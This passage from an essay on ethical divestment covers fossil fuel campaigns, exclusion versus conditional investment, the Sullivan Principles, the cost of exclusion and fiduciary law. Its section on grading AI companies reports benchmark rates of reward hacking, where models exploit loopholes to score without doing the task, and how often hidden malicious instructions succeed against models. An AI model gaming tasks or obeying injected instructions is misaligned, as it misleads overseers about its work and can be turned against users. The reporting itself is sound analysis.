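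Lenferna develops the moral claim from an argument by Katie Ullman, who co-founded a divestment campaign at Vanderbilt University. Ullman borrowed the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of moral importance. Fossil fuels cause suffering and death, and she thought investors could move their money into clean energy without such a sacrifice.

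Lenferna asks who Ullman thinks would be sacrificing nothing. If she means the investor, she may well be right, but an investor's returns have little bearing on whether society should give up fossil fuels. If she means society, she is wrong, because millions of people depend on the industry for jobs, energy or public revenue. If she means that the gains outweigh the losses, Lenferna agrees, but thinks this leaves out what society owes to the people who lose out and understates how serious the harms are.

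He proposes instead that people have a collective duty to move away from fossil fuels, at least as fast as the Paris Agreement requires, to avoid "grave, widespread, unnecessary harm". "Unnecessary" is an important qualifier. A diesel ambulance adds slightly to warming, but it should still be used if no electric one is available. As alternatives improve, the same emissions become harder to justify.

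This is a strong case for ending the fossil fuel era, but it doesn't by itself show that a college should sell its fossil fuel shares. The college could act on a collective duty to burn less by replacing its boilers, lobbying for a carbon tax or voting its shares against new drilling. Lenferna calls divestment one contribution and says the duty requires much more. To justify selling, the college still needs an argument from taint, benefit, leverage or stigma. In *The Morality of Divestment*, Moss (2017) also separates the arguments for divestment and thinks they differ in strength.

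### Drivers, poor countries and state oil companies

Customers burn most of the oil that oil companies sell. In *Fossil fuel divestment*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, asks how anyone can buy fuel from a company they think should have no capital. The question is especially difficult for the taint argument, because a driver who buys fuel pays the company, while a college that buys a second-hand share pays the previous owner.

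Lenferna accepts that users have duties too, and that people should not consume things whose use contributes to harming others unless they have a strong enough moral reason. But he thinks household cuts are too small to solve the problem, and that pushing for structural change matters more. A driver and an oil company can both be responsible for emissions, since neither could produce them alone. But they differ in how easily they can stop. A college can replace its oil shares in a day, but it may need ten years to replace its heating system. Selling the shares would be hypocritical only if the college had no intention of changing the heating.

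Alex Epstein, whom Lenferna describes as a fossil fuel lobbyist, argues in *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* that people should use more of these fuels because prosperity depends on them. Lenferna replies that many such arguments are industry propaganda made in bad faith. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Epstein is wrong. Lenferna's better reply is that Epstein counts the benefits of fossil fuels without properly counting their harms or the alternatives. The carbon budget argument also doesn't require anyone to stop using fossil fuels overnight. A budget of 690 billion tonnes would last about 16 years at the current rate of emissions, and longer if emissions fall. Over 300 civil society groups have signed the Lofoten Declaration in support of a "managed decline".

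The objection is harder to answer for poor countries. Global Carbon Budget projects that India's fossil emissions will rise by 4.4% in 2026, and many Indians still use little energy. Lenferna argues that a fast transition is better for the poor because warming hurts them most, provided that rich countries cut first and help to pay. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has defended the looser 2°C target partly out of concern for poverty. They disagree about how fast to cut emissions, but neither position requires American investors to finance new oil fields at home.

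Companies can also change, so Sachs and Sachs recommend engagement as a responsible alternative to selling shares. Campaigners typically reply that fossil fuel companies are unlike companies that make clothes, food or electronics, according to an article on the website Resilience. A clothing company can stop using sweatshops and still sell shirts, but an oil company that accepted the carbon budget might have to write off most of what it owns, and its other shareholders would probably vote against that.

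The reply is too sweeping for power companies, which can close coal plants and build wind farms. Even an oil company could stop exploring, run down its existing fields and return the money to shareholders. Investors who prefer engagement can therefore fairly judge whether it is working by whether the company still spends money to find or open new fields.

State-owned producers are the most serious problem for anyone who hopes that divestment will cut emissions, because investors can't sell shares in reserves that a state owns directly. McKibben's total of 2,795 billion tonnes included the reserves of states and their companies, although the version on 350.org's website, which the World Business Academy quotes, attributes it to "fossil fuel corporations". Lenferna notes that companies listed on stock exchanges hold only a small part of the world's reserves.

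Suppose a listed company cancels a field that would have produced 100 barrels a day. The price of oil rises slightly, so state producers pump 60 barrels more and drivers use 40 fewer. Emissions fall, but by less than half what the cancelled field would have caused. If state producers had plenty of cheap oil to spare, emissions might hardly fall.

This weakens the leverage argument far more than the moral claim, because a company's plan doesn't become acceptable when a government has the same plan. It also gives campaigners a reason to care more about laws than share prices. A carbon tax that leads drivers to buy less petrol reduces sales for both Exxon and state companies.

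### What the argument relied on

When McKibben wrote, people had already warmed the planet by about 0.8°C, and by 2025 Forster and colleagues put the figure at 1.37°C. Trustees who distrusted computer models could look at temperature records instead. They still had to accept a forecast, but it was mostly a forecast of further warming from a cause whose effects scientists had already measured.

Trustees also didn't have to judge the science themselves. Torcello, in *The Acceleration of Global Warming as Crime Against Humanity*, begins his moral case for divestment with the scientific consensus that people are causing the warming, which he considers established beyond reasonable doubt. The consensus is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest, because it covers the cause of warming but not exactly how much damage 3°C would do or what a college should do with its endowment. But it was enough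 to stop a board from treating the basic facts as a matter of opinion.

The carbon budget let anyone compare oil companies' planned production with a limit that governments had endorsed. Critics of frontier AI can't yet make such a comparison. Before campaigners had the budget, they could say only that oil companies emitted too much, and the companies could answer that everyone emits something. The budget was uncertain, and choosing an 80% chance of staying below 2°C over an even chance was as much a moral decision as a scientific one. But the reserves were so large that the uncertainty hardly mattered. On Forster and colleagues' figures, even a budget with only a one-in-ten chance of staying below 2°C is 2,300 billion tonnes, still less than McKibben's total for reserves.

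Finally, people could get energy from other sources. If nothing could replace coal and oil, hospitals and heating might depend on burning them, and Lenferna could not call the resulting harm unnecessary. The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). That isn't yet enough for a lasting fall. Fossil emissions are set to drop by 0.4% in 2026, but largely because the conflict with Iran has disrupted oil supplies, and coal emissions are still rising slightly. The case against a company therefore depends partly on what its customers could use instead. It is stronger against a new coal mine supplying power stations, which wind and solar can increasingly replace, than against a refinery making fuel for long-haul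 flights.

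## Excluding the worst companies or the whole industry

A fund that excludes all tobacco companies has a rule everyone can understand. But the rule treats a company that stops advertising to teenagers the same as one that doesn't, so no company can win the fund's investment by improving. Excluding only the worst companies gives all of them a reason to improve, provided the investor can tell which are worst. The investor still invests in the rest, though, and they may cite that investment as proof of good behaviour.

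### Paying for reform

In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022) compare the two policies in a model of a single company in a harmful industry. The company can reform, which reduces the harm it does and its profits. It also plans to sell new shares and expand. A large responsible investor announces in advance either that she will never own the company's shares or that she will buy them if it reforms.

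Suppose the company has $500 million of plant and will sell 10 million new shares to build more. Every $1,000 of plant causes a tonne of pollution a year. The shares trade at $50. Reform would lower the share price by $5 because of lost profits, and the investor's purchases would raise it by $10.

| | She never buys | She buys if it reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Share price without reform | $50 | $50 |
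| Share price with reform | $45 | $55 |
| What the company does | Doesn't reform | Reforms |
| Plant after the share sale | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Pollution if reform cuts it by 20% per unit | 1,000,000 tonnes | 840,000 tonnes |
| Pollution if reform cuts it by 2% per unit | 1,000,000 tonnes | 1,029,000 tonnes |

The conditional promise makes the company bigger, because it sells its new shares at a higher price. In Edmans and colleagues' equation, harm is proportional to

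size × (1 − ξ)

where ξ is the fraction of harm that reform removes. In this example, the promise reduces pollution if ξ is more than about 5%. They suggest that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, which are hard to make less harmful, and that conditional investment may suit fossil fuels, because an oil company can develop clean energy. They also point out that the investor should reward the companies that have improved most. If she simply buys the cleanest, she may be paying companies that were always clean.

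The investor in the example can move the share price by a fifth, which few investors can do. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment lowers the price of a $50 share by about two cents. If a promise to buy raises the price by a similar amount, shareholders gain only from reforms that cost the company less than about two cents a share. Edmans and colleagues find that bargain hunters weaken both exclusion and conditional investment but weaken exclusion more, so conditional investment looks better by comparison even though its own effect shrinks.

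The company also has to believe the investor's promise to buy if it reforms. Once it has reformed, an investor who cares only about pollution would rather not buy, since her money would help it expand. An investor who also wants profits will buy anyway, so some interest in profit makes the promise more credible. In the latest version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues conclude that companies reform only if the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. One recommendation from research described by the University of Rochester is that responsible investors publicly commit to paying more for companies that have cleaned up.

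Hartzmark and Shue compare excluding whole industries with excluding individual companies, using the example of a heavy polluter and a clean company that each have sales of $35 billion. They set the polluter's cost of capital one percentage point higher than the clean company's. Powell (2026) explains in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* that total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes if the two are in different industries and fall by 18,326 tonnes if they are competitors. The results differ because customers can switch to a cleaner cement maker but can't use software in place of cement. The direction of these effects matters more than their size, because each is less than 0.2% of the polluter's initial emissions of about 46 million tonnes.

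### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan originally wanted American companies to leave South Africa. He pressed for this as a director of General Motors, but by 1975 he had not persuaded any company to go, according to The Harvard Crimson, so he decided to try to change how they behaved there. He launched his code on 1 March 1977, as Webb (2023) recounts in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*. It asked companies to desegregate their workplaces, pay people equally for comparable work, and train and promote black employees. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded their progress, largely from the companies' own reports. American investors used the code to choose targets, and campaigners singled out companies that did not follow it, according to Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles*.

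In October 1981, 144 of about 350 American companies in South Africa (41%) were signatories, according to Schmidt's *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*. In 1987, the figure was 127 of 200 (64%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*. The share may have risen partly because other companies left the country. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* that signatories had also given $200 million to community projects.

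The code therefore seems to have changed what companies did, but they could meet all its original requirements, such as desegregating canteens, while apartheid continued and black South Africans still could not vote. Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985) described compliance as the "litmus test of corporate civility" and listed the code under the heading of undermining divestment. Sullivan had some sympathy with this criticism. In 1984 he extended the code, asking companies to work against unjust laws as well, although critics on the right already found it too demanding. Huber's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984) called it a "bureaucratic quagmire".

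Sullivan then said he would call on American companies to withdraw if apartheid had not ended by 31 May 1987. He said he had commitments totalling $50 billion from managers of pension funds, school funds and other investments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*. The deadline changed the incentive for signatories. A company could desegregate its own factory but could not repeal the pass laws, so even perfect compliance would not protect it after May. It could lobby the South African government harder, but it might just as easily leave the lobbying to other companies.

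In June 1987 Sullivan abandoned the code and called for complete withdrawal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported that a council of 104 chief executives said they regretted his decision and would keep following the principles. The decision probably affected trustees more than companies, many of which had already left. *Sullivan Principles*, a campaigners' account, notes that investors could no longer cite the code as a reason not to divest. A university that had relied on his grades now had to justify trusting them after he had abandoned the code.

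### Coal mines and oil companies

In 2014 Stanford University ruled out direct investment in companies whose main business was mining coal, but it did not exclude oil and gas companies. The policy was selective among fossil fuels, but within coal mining it excluded the whole industry, because a company could avoid exclusion only by ceasing to be mainly a coal company, not by running its mines more responsibly.

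The quickest way for a company to leave coal is to sell its mines, which may not help anyone. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 1,105 American plants that companies sold between 2000 and 2020. Toxic pollution at the plants did not detectably fall after the sale, but the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply. An investor who wants to reward companies for leaving coal should therefore ask whether they closed their mines or sold them.

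In 2018 the Church of England's General Synod voted to divest by 2023 from fossil fuel companies that were not on track to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, which left five years for talks with the companies. In 2023 BP announced that it would cut its oil and gas output more slowly than it had promised. Later that year the Church's investment bodies excluded Shell, BP, ExxonMobil and other large producers for not meeting the Synod's condition.

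Unsurprisingly, the Church's conditions failed to change these companies, since it owned a tiny part of each and was asking them to give up much of their future business. But the deadline stopped talks from going on indefinitely, and the Church could point to a published standard when it sold its shares. When every large producer fails to meet the standard, a conditional policy excludes much the same companies as a blanket one, but a company that changes can become eligible for investment again.

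These cases suggest that an investor should exclude every producer if the product itself does the harm and no realistic reform would remove much of it, as with landmines. Setting conditions for investment is a better fit if the product is acceptable and outsiders can check how companies behave, as when a clothing company agrees to let inspectors into its factories. Oil is a harder case because the product is harmful but useful reforms exist. If the harm comes from conduct that nobody can observe, a targeted policy may reward the companies that write the best reports.

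### Grading AI companies

The obvious candidate for a ranking of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

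| Company | Overall grade | Previous edition | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

An investor could use this table to make very different lists. If she excludes every company with an F overall, she avoids three. If she rewards improvement, as Edmans and colleagues recommend, only Meta qualifies. If she cares mainly about catastrophe and wants at least a C for existential safety, she excludes all nine. She also can't use the existential safety grades to choose among the bottom six companies, which all have the same grade.

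The index grades companies' practices, not how dangerous their systems are. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the companies were selected. In Edmans and colleagues' equation, harm depends on size as well as conduct, and for AI the relevant size is probably how capable a company's models are. A careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with the strongest model. A ranking for investors would need to consider both conduct and capability.

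An overall grade can also hide a serious wrong in one area. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. In the index, good marks for transparency can offset bad ones for military work. Under the Norwegian fund's conduct criteria, a company that helps to commit atrocities can't offset that with better reporting.

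The Future of Life Institute also bases its grades mostly on what companies disclose, and it acknowledges that it can't independently verify their claims. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These actions may indicate that a company takes the risk seriously, but they don't make its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

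Companies' promises are especially weak evidence. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. An investor who bought shares because of such a pledge would have paid for a reform that never happened. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) similarly distinguishes companies' sustainability aspirations from their performance.

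Investors could rely more on tests of how models behave. The safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A company's rank therefore depends on which test and which model an investor picks. Companies can also train their models to do well on published tests.

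External audits might help show what tests can't, such as whether managers would halt a dangerous project. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish their findings, investors will have better evidence than the companies' own statements. But auditors may be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

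### The product or the conduct

People who think that nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely will see the top companies in any ranking as only the least bad. To them, Anthropic's C+ has little bearing on the main danger, which is the product itself. Those who think the danger depends mostly on how carefully a company tests and controls its models have good reason to prefer the more careful companies. The index can't settle this disagreement, although its grades for existential safety suggest that even the highest-ranked companies need to improve a great deal.

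A conditional exclusion could partly accommodate both views. An investor could exclude every frontier developer but promise to readmit any that agreed not to train systems beyond a certain capability and let outsiders verify its compliance. A company could meet this condition and still sell its existing models, much as Textron stopped making cluster munitions but kept its other products.

But the most valuable reform, slowing or pausing development, would probably also be the most expensive. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind say they support having that option, but only if rivals stop too. No plausible promise from investors would compensate one company for stopping alone. Investors could more realistically ask for cheaper reforms, such as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. These may be worth having, but a company could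 adopt them all and still build a system it can't control.

### Chip makers and cloud providers

The Future of Life Institute grades only companies that develop models, so its index doesn't cover Nvidia's chips or the data centres that Amazon and Microsoft rent out. An investor who excludes the "AI industry" has to decide whether to exclude these suppliers too. A chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so it is more like a Caterpillar bulldozer than a part made specially for a missile.

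A revenue threshold, like the Norwegian fund's for coal, would cover a company that sells mainly AI chips but could miss Google, which develops frontier models and earns most of its money from advertising. An AI rule could also cover any company that trains models above a certain size, whatever else it sells, just as the fund's later rule covered very large coal producers.

Suppliers would need separate conditions, because an index of model developers covers little of what matters about them. An investor could ask a cloud provider whether it knows who is training very large models in its data centres, and whether it would cut off a customer that refused an audit. The investor would then have no reason to exclude a provider for selling ordinary computing power to a bank. Suppliers that also make their own models, such as Nvidia, would be subject to the conditions for developers too. In Gray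 Swan's tests, hidden instructions succeeded against one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time.

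## What exclusion costs the investor

Excluding chip makers and cloud providers can rule out a large part of the stock market, so the cost matters more than it did for tobacco. An investor earns less if the excluded shares do better on average than the ones she holds instead. She also loses some diversification, which makes her returns stray from the market's even if they are no lower on average. *Tracking error* measures how far they typically stray.

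Suppose tobacco makes up 1% of an index, and an investor who excludes it spreads the money over all the other shares in proportion. In any year she falls behind the index by

w × (return on excluded shares − return on the rest)

where w is the excluded shares' weight in the index, here 1%. If tobacco returns 30% and everything else returns 10%, the index returns 10.2% and she gets 10%. Tracking error is the standard deviation of this gap. If the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, her tracking error is 0.2 points, and in about two years out of three she will be within 0.2 points of her average gap.

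Straying costs her something even if she beats the index as often as she trails it, because she bears extra risk without being paid for it. If the index is the best available mix of shares and her portfolio is equally sensitive to market swings, the extra risk is as bad for her as losing a yearly return of

market premium × (√(1 + t²) − 1)

where t is her tracking error divided by the market's volatility. With a market premium of six points and a volatility of 15%, a tracking error of one point is equivalent to losing about 0.01 points a year, while five points is equivalent to losing about 0.32. The cost rises roughly with the square of the tracking error, so a long exclusion list can cost far more than a short one.

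### Do shunned shares earn more?

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) gave the best-known estimate of the lost return. It identified 193 American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies that had been listed at some time since 1926, of which 56 were left in 2006. Hong and Kacperczyk calculated the return on a portfolio that held equal amounts of each of these "sin stocks" and bet against companies in similar businesses, such as food, soft drinks, restaurants and hotels. From 1965 to 2006, the sin stocks outperformed the comparison companies by 26 basis points a month, or about 3% a year, after adjusting for market movements and for company size, valuation and recent performance. A second test, which compared individual companies with similar characteristics, gave a difference of 29 basis points a month.

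Hong and Kacperczyk attribute this *sin-stock premium* to investors who avoid such companies for fear of criticism. Institutions owned about 23% of a typical sin stock and 28% of a comparable stock. The gap came from investors such as pension funds and universities, since mutual funds and hedge funds did not avoid sin stocks. The investors who remain want a higher return, especially when the companies face lawsuits. Tobacco stocks may have done well partly because the lawsuits ended better than investors expected, but the premium was still 21 basis points a month when tobacco companies were left out.

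Even with a premium of this size, excluding sin stocks costs most investors little, because these stocks are a small part of the market. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that alcohol, tobacco and weapons stocks averaged 2.5% of the American market's value. If they return three percentage points a year more than other stocks, a $100 million fund that excludes them gives up about $75,000 a year.

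Blitz and Fabozzi also doubted that shunning had anything to do with the premium. Using American data from 1963 to 2016, they found that sin stocks beat the market by 0.47% a month after adjusting for market risk alone. They then adjusted for high profitability and cautious expansion as well, two traits that tend to go with higher returns and that economists had more recently added to their standard models. Sin companies typically have both traits, and after this adjustment the premium was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Europe it turned slightly negative. According to Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, Richey got a similar result, with an advantage of 2.5 to 2.9% a year on the older models shrinking to 0.1% on the newer one.

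On this evidence, cigarette makers' shares did well for the same reasons as shares in any other profitable company that invested little in expansion. An investor who excludes tobacco gives up these returns, but she can recover them by buying more shares in other companies with these traits. However, shunning a company could itself make it expand cautiously, by raising its cost of capital. Adjusting for cautious expansion would then remove part of the effect that the test is meant to measure.

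Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, argue that when some investors refuse to hold tobacco shares, the others demand a premium, or higher return, on any share that adds to the risk tobacco shares have in common, even if nobody boycotts that share. To test this, they built a portfolio of alcohol, coal and tobacco shares and removed its correlation with the market. Industries that moved with the portfolio earned more from 1999 to 2012, with an estimated premium of 1.33% a month, or about 16% a year, for moving one for one with it. Over the longer period from 1963, the premium was about 40% as large, which fits their theory because few funds formally screened out such shares before the late 1990s.

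The size of the estimate is a reason for caution. Tobacco shares moved by 1.2% for every 1% move in the boycott portfolio, so on these figures their holders earned about an extra 19% a year because other investors avoided the shares. The portfolio's average return was only 0.77% a month, and 14 years is a short time for measuring average returns. Luo and Balvers found that lawsuits, hard-to-sell shares and lack of attention did not explain the result. But their main comparisons were with the older models, and Blitz and Fabozzi had also found that those models could not explain the returns on sin stocks.

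The cost-of-capital model described earlier also makes it hard to attribute the whole premium to shunning. It implied that tobacco's required return would rise by about one basis point a year if investors with a fifth of all capital refused to hold it, while Hong and Kacperczyk's premium is about 300 basis points. They say that their figures fit a version of the model by Heinkel and colleagues, so the predicted effect depends heavily on how easily other shares can replace the refused ones. The tests don't rule out a boycott premium, but most of the extra return probably had other causes.

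Economists are having a similar argument about carbon. In 2021 Kacperczyk and Patrick Bolton reported that companies with higher emissions earned higher returns. But emissions rise with sales, and investors learn a year's emissions only after the year is over. A steelmaker that has an unexpectedly good year will emit more and see its shares rise, even if investors demanded no premium for holding them. Shaojun Zhang later used only figures that investors had at the time, and found that the carbon premium disappeared worldwide and turned negative in the United States.

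### What funds have lost

The anti-apartheid movement asked investors to give up shares in some of America's biggest companies, so trustees had good reason to ask about the cost. Blake Grossman and William Sharpe estimated it in their 1986 paper, *Financial Implications of South Africa Divestment*. According to Kurtz and Ramaan (2008), they found that companies doing business in South Africa returned an extra 0.77%, other things equal. The difference was statistically significant only for 1960 to 1975, when it reached 2.05%, and it turned negative between 1975 and 1983. Trustees would therefore have expected a substantial loss from divesting if they relied on the first period, but a small gain if they relied on the second.

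Grossman and Sharpe also estimated that moving a $1 billion portfolio into companies without South African business could incur one-off trading costs of as little as 0.41% of its value, or $4.1 million. They assumed that the fund was in no hurry and that other investors did not suspect it of selling because it knew something bad about the companies.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, decided in 2000 to sell its tobacco shares. By 2016 its consultants estimated the cost at more than $3 billion, but the board kept the exclusion. That cost is roughly 0.1% of the fund a year. It also depends on the starting date, because CalPERS sold soon after lawsuits had pushed tobacco share prices down. A fund that sold a few years earlier would have avoided that fall.

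Norges Bank publishes an estimate of what exclusions cost the Norwegian oil fund, comparing the return on the fund's share index with what it would have been without them. Around 2020 it put the loss at a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. Excluding companies for products such as tobacco and weapons had lowered returns, while excluding companies for their conduct had made up some of the loss.

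These records cover only a few portfolios in particular decades, so they are weak evidence of what the next exclusion will cost. One industry's good or bad luck can easily outweigh a premium of a few points.

### If exclusion costs nothing, does it do anything?

Many fund managers sell ethical investing as a way to do good without losing money. In *Virtue is its Own Reward* (2017), Cliff Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR, objected to promoting exclusions as a way to raise returns. He thinks a lower expected return is "precisely the point", according to Institutional Investor's *ESG May Help the World But It Won’t Help Your Portfolio*. The extra return that a tobacco company's remaining shareholders earn is also the company's extra cost of capital. If they earn no extra return, exclusion is putting no pressure on the company through its share price.

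This is a problem for a campaigner who tells trustees that divestment will squeeze oil companies at no cost to the fund. But the fund's loss can be tiny even when the premium isn't, because the loss is the premium multiplied by the excluded shares' weight in the index. If a boycott raised a coal company's cost of capital by one percentage point and the company made up 0.1% of the index, an investor who excluded it would lose a thousandth of a percentage point a year.

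Timing can also hide a boycott's pressure on a company. Suppose a share that earns $1 a year falls from $10 to $9 as the boycott spreads. The company's cost of capital rises from 10% to 11.1%, but an investor who sold at $10 has avoided a 10% loss. If she earns 10% a year elsewhere, a shareholder who kept the share and reinvested the dividends in it will take more than ten years to catch up. Luo and Balvers started their main test in 1999 partly because falling prices while a boycott spreads would make the premium look too small.

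Companies can also face pressure from sources other than their share price. When banks stopped lending to coal companies, a university that had sold its coal shares lost nothing by the banks' decision. Campaigners who rely on stigma don't need the excluded shares to earn a premium, since a law can close a mine whatever its shares return. Conversely, if Blitz and Fabozzi are right, investors who excluded tobacco gave up good returns without making capital any more expensive for the companies.

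### Excluding AI shares

Tobacco's record is a poor guide to the cost of excluding AI-related companies. Sin stocks were cheap and the companies behind them expanded cautiously, whereas the largest technology companies are spending heavily on AI. Few investors shun these companies, so there is little reason to expect their shares to earn the extra return that a boycott can create. An investor who excludes them might therefore give up no return on average, but she would face a much greater risk that her returns would differ from the index's.

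The Equable Institute, which studies public pensions, estimated that the 25 largest American public pension systems held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. About 85% of this was in fifteen companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. CalPERS had $65.2 billion, or 10.4% of its assets, in AI-related companies on 30 June 2026.

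The table compares excluding one large company with excluding all fifteen. It assumes that CalPERS divides its AI holdings among companies in the same proportions as the 25 systems combined. The holding in the single company is the average for the seven largest. An index fund has larger weights because it owns no bonds or property, and the weights shown for it are round numbers chosen for illustration. The tracking errors assume that the gap in returns between the excluded shares and the rest has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for one company and 15 for all fifteen, whose ups and downs partly cancel out.

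| | CalPERS, one company | CalPERS, all fifteen | Index fund, one company | Index fund, all fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the portfolio | 0.9% | 8.9% | 4% | 40% |
| Return lost if the excluded shares do 10 points better than their replacements | 0.09 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| Tracking error | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.2 points | 6 points |

If the fifteen companies beat their replacements by 10 percentage points in one year, CalPERS would miss about $5.5 billion, more than its consultants estimated it missed over some fifteen years without tobacco. It would gain as much if they did 10 points worse, so an investor who thinks AI shares are overpriced may see the exclusion as a good bet. For the index fund, the extra risk alone is as bad as losing about 0.02 percentage points of return a year if it excludes one company and 0.46 points if it excludes all fifteen.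 On these assumptions, excluding all fifteen is over twenty times as bad as excluding the one, although they are only ten times as large by value.

The fifteen include companies only indirectly involved in frontier AI, such as KLA and Lam Research, which make equipment for chip factories. An investor could keep these and still object to companies that fund developers or sell them computing power. But the seven largest companies account for about three quarters of the fifteen's value, so keeping the smaller suppliers would not shrink the exclusion much. Excluding a developer may cost nothing if the index doesn't contain it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was not yet in the S&P 500 in November 2026 because its shares had traded for less than a year, so a fund that tracked that index could exclude it without departing from the index.

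An investor can reduce her tracking error by replacing excluded shares with similar ones. If she excludes only Nvidia, she can buy more of Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, which also gain when companies build data centres. This works less well if she excludes all fifteen companies, because they include the best substitutes.

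## Fiduciary duty: when the law permits ethical exclusion

A trustee who excludes AI companies takes these financial risks with other people's money, so the law limits the reasons for which she may exclude them. Her fiduciary duty has two main parts, loyalty and prudence. Loyalty means acting for the people or purposes that the fund serves, not for herself or anyone else. Prudence means investing with the care and skill of a competent person in the same job, which normally includes taking advice and spreading the money across many investments. Picking a good fund because her brother runs it is disloyal, though it may not be imprudent. She can also be loyal but imprudent, for example if she puts all the money into one company because she honestly believes it will make the members rich.

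What loyalty requires depends on what the money is for. A pension fund exists to pay pensions to particular people, who can say what they want and can sometimes sue. A charity exists for a purpose, such as relieving poverty, so it has no particular people who can agree to give up some of its income. Students at English universities, which are generally charities, can campaign for divestment, but the endowment exists to support education and research, not to express the students' views.

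### Miners, clergy and climate charities

In the early 1980s the National Union of Mineworkers appointed half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. These trustees blocked an investment plan because it would have increased investment overseas and in energy companies that competed with coal, both of which union policy opposed.

In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985) the judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against the union's trustees. The scheme existed to provide financial benefits, so the trustees had to set aside their own opinions and seek the best return for its members, allowing for risk. The union could argue that miners needed a healthy coal industry, but retired miners depended more on the fund than on the pits, and refusing to buy oil shares was unlikely to keep a pit open.

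As an exception, Megarry accepted that a lower return from investments the beneficiaries approved of might be in their interests if they were all adults with strong moral views, though he thought such cases would be very rare. According to Allen (2022), in *Fiduciaries and the power of investment*, later judges have described the trustees' duty as promoting the purpose of the trust, not the beneficiaries' best interests. The difference is limited, because the purpose of a pension scheme is still to pay pensions.

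*Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992) concerned a charity that managed money to support Church of England clergy. The commissioners already excluded investments in arms, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, but the Bishop of Oxford and two other priests wanted stricter limits on investment in South Africa. They asked the court to declare that the commissioners must have regard to promoting the Christian faith and must not act incompatibly with it.

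The judge, Donald Nicholls, refused. The commissioners already took their purposes into account, and the declarations would not tell them what to do when Christians disagreed about whether an investment was wrong. He said charities should normally seek the highest return that is commercially prudent, since most of them need money, but he described three situations in which other considerations could matter:

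- An investment may conflict directly with the charity's work, as tobacco shares would for a cancer charity. The trustees should then avoid it.
- An investment may drive away donors or make people unwilling to accept the charity's help. The trustees should weigh that loss against the cost of exclusion.
- Some people may object to an investment on moral grounds. The trustees may accommodate them if there is no risk of significant financial detriment, but they must not make "moral statements at the expense of the charity".

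For thirty years it was unclear whether a charity could ever hold an investment that conflicted directly with its purposes. Two environmental and anti-poverty charities, with about £64 million between them, brought the question to court in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022). They had already sold their fossil fuel holdings, except for single shares that let them press the companies at shareholder meetings. They wanted to exclude, as far as they could, every investment not in line with the Paris Agreement.

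The trustees' investment manager estimated that the new policy would exclude about 20% of possible investments. The Charity Commission's barrister said it would exclude over half of publicly traded companies, because it normally required an above-average environmental and social rating. The trustees admitted that they could not say how much money the charities might lose, but they set a target return of four percentage points a year above inflation, which their manager accepted.

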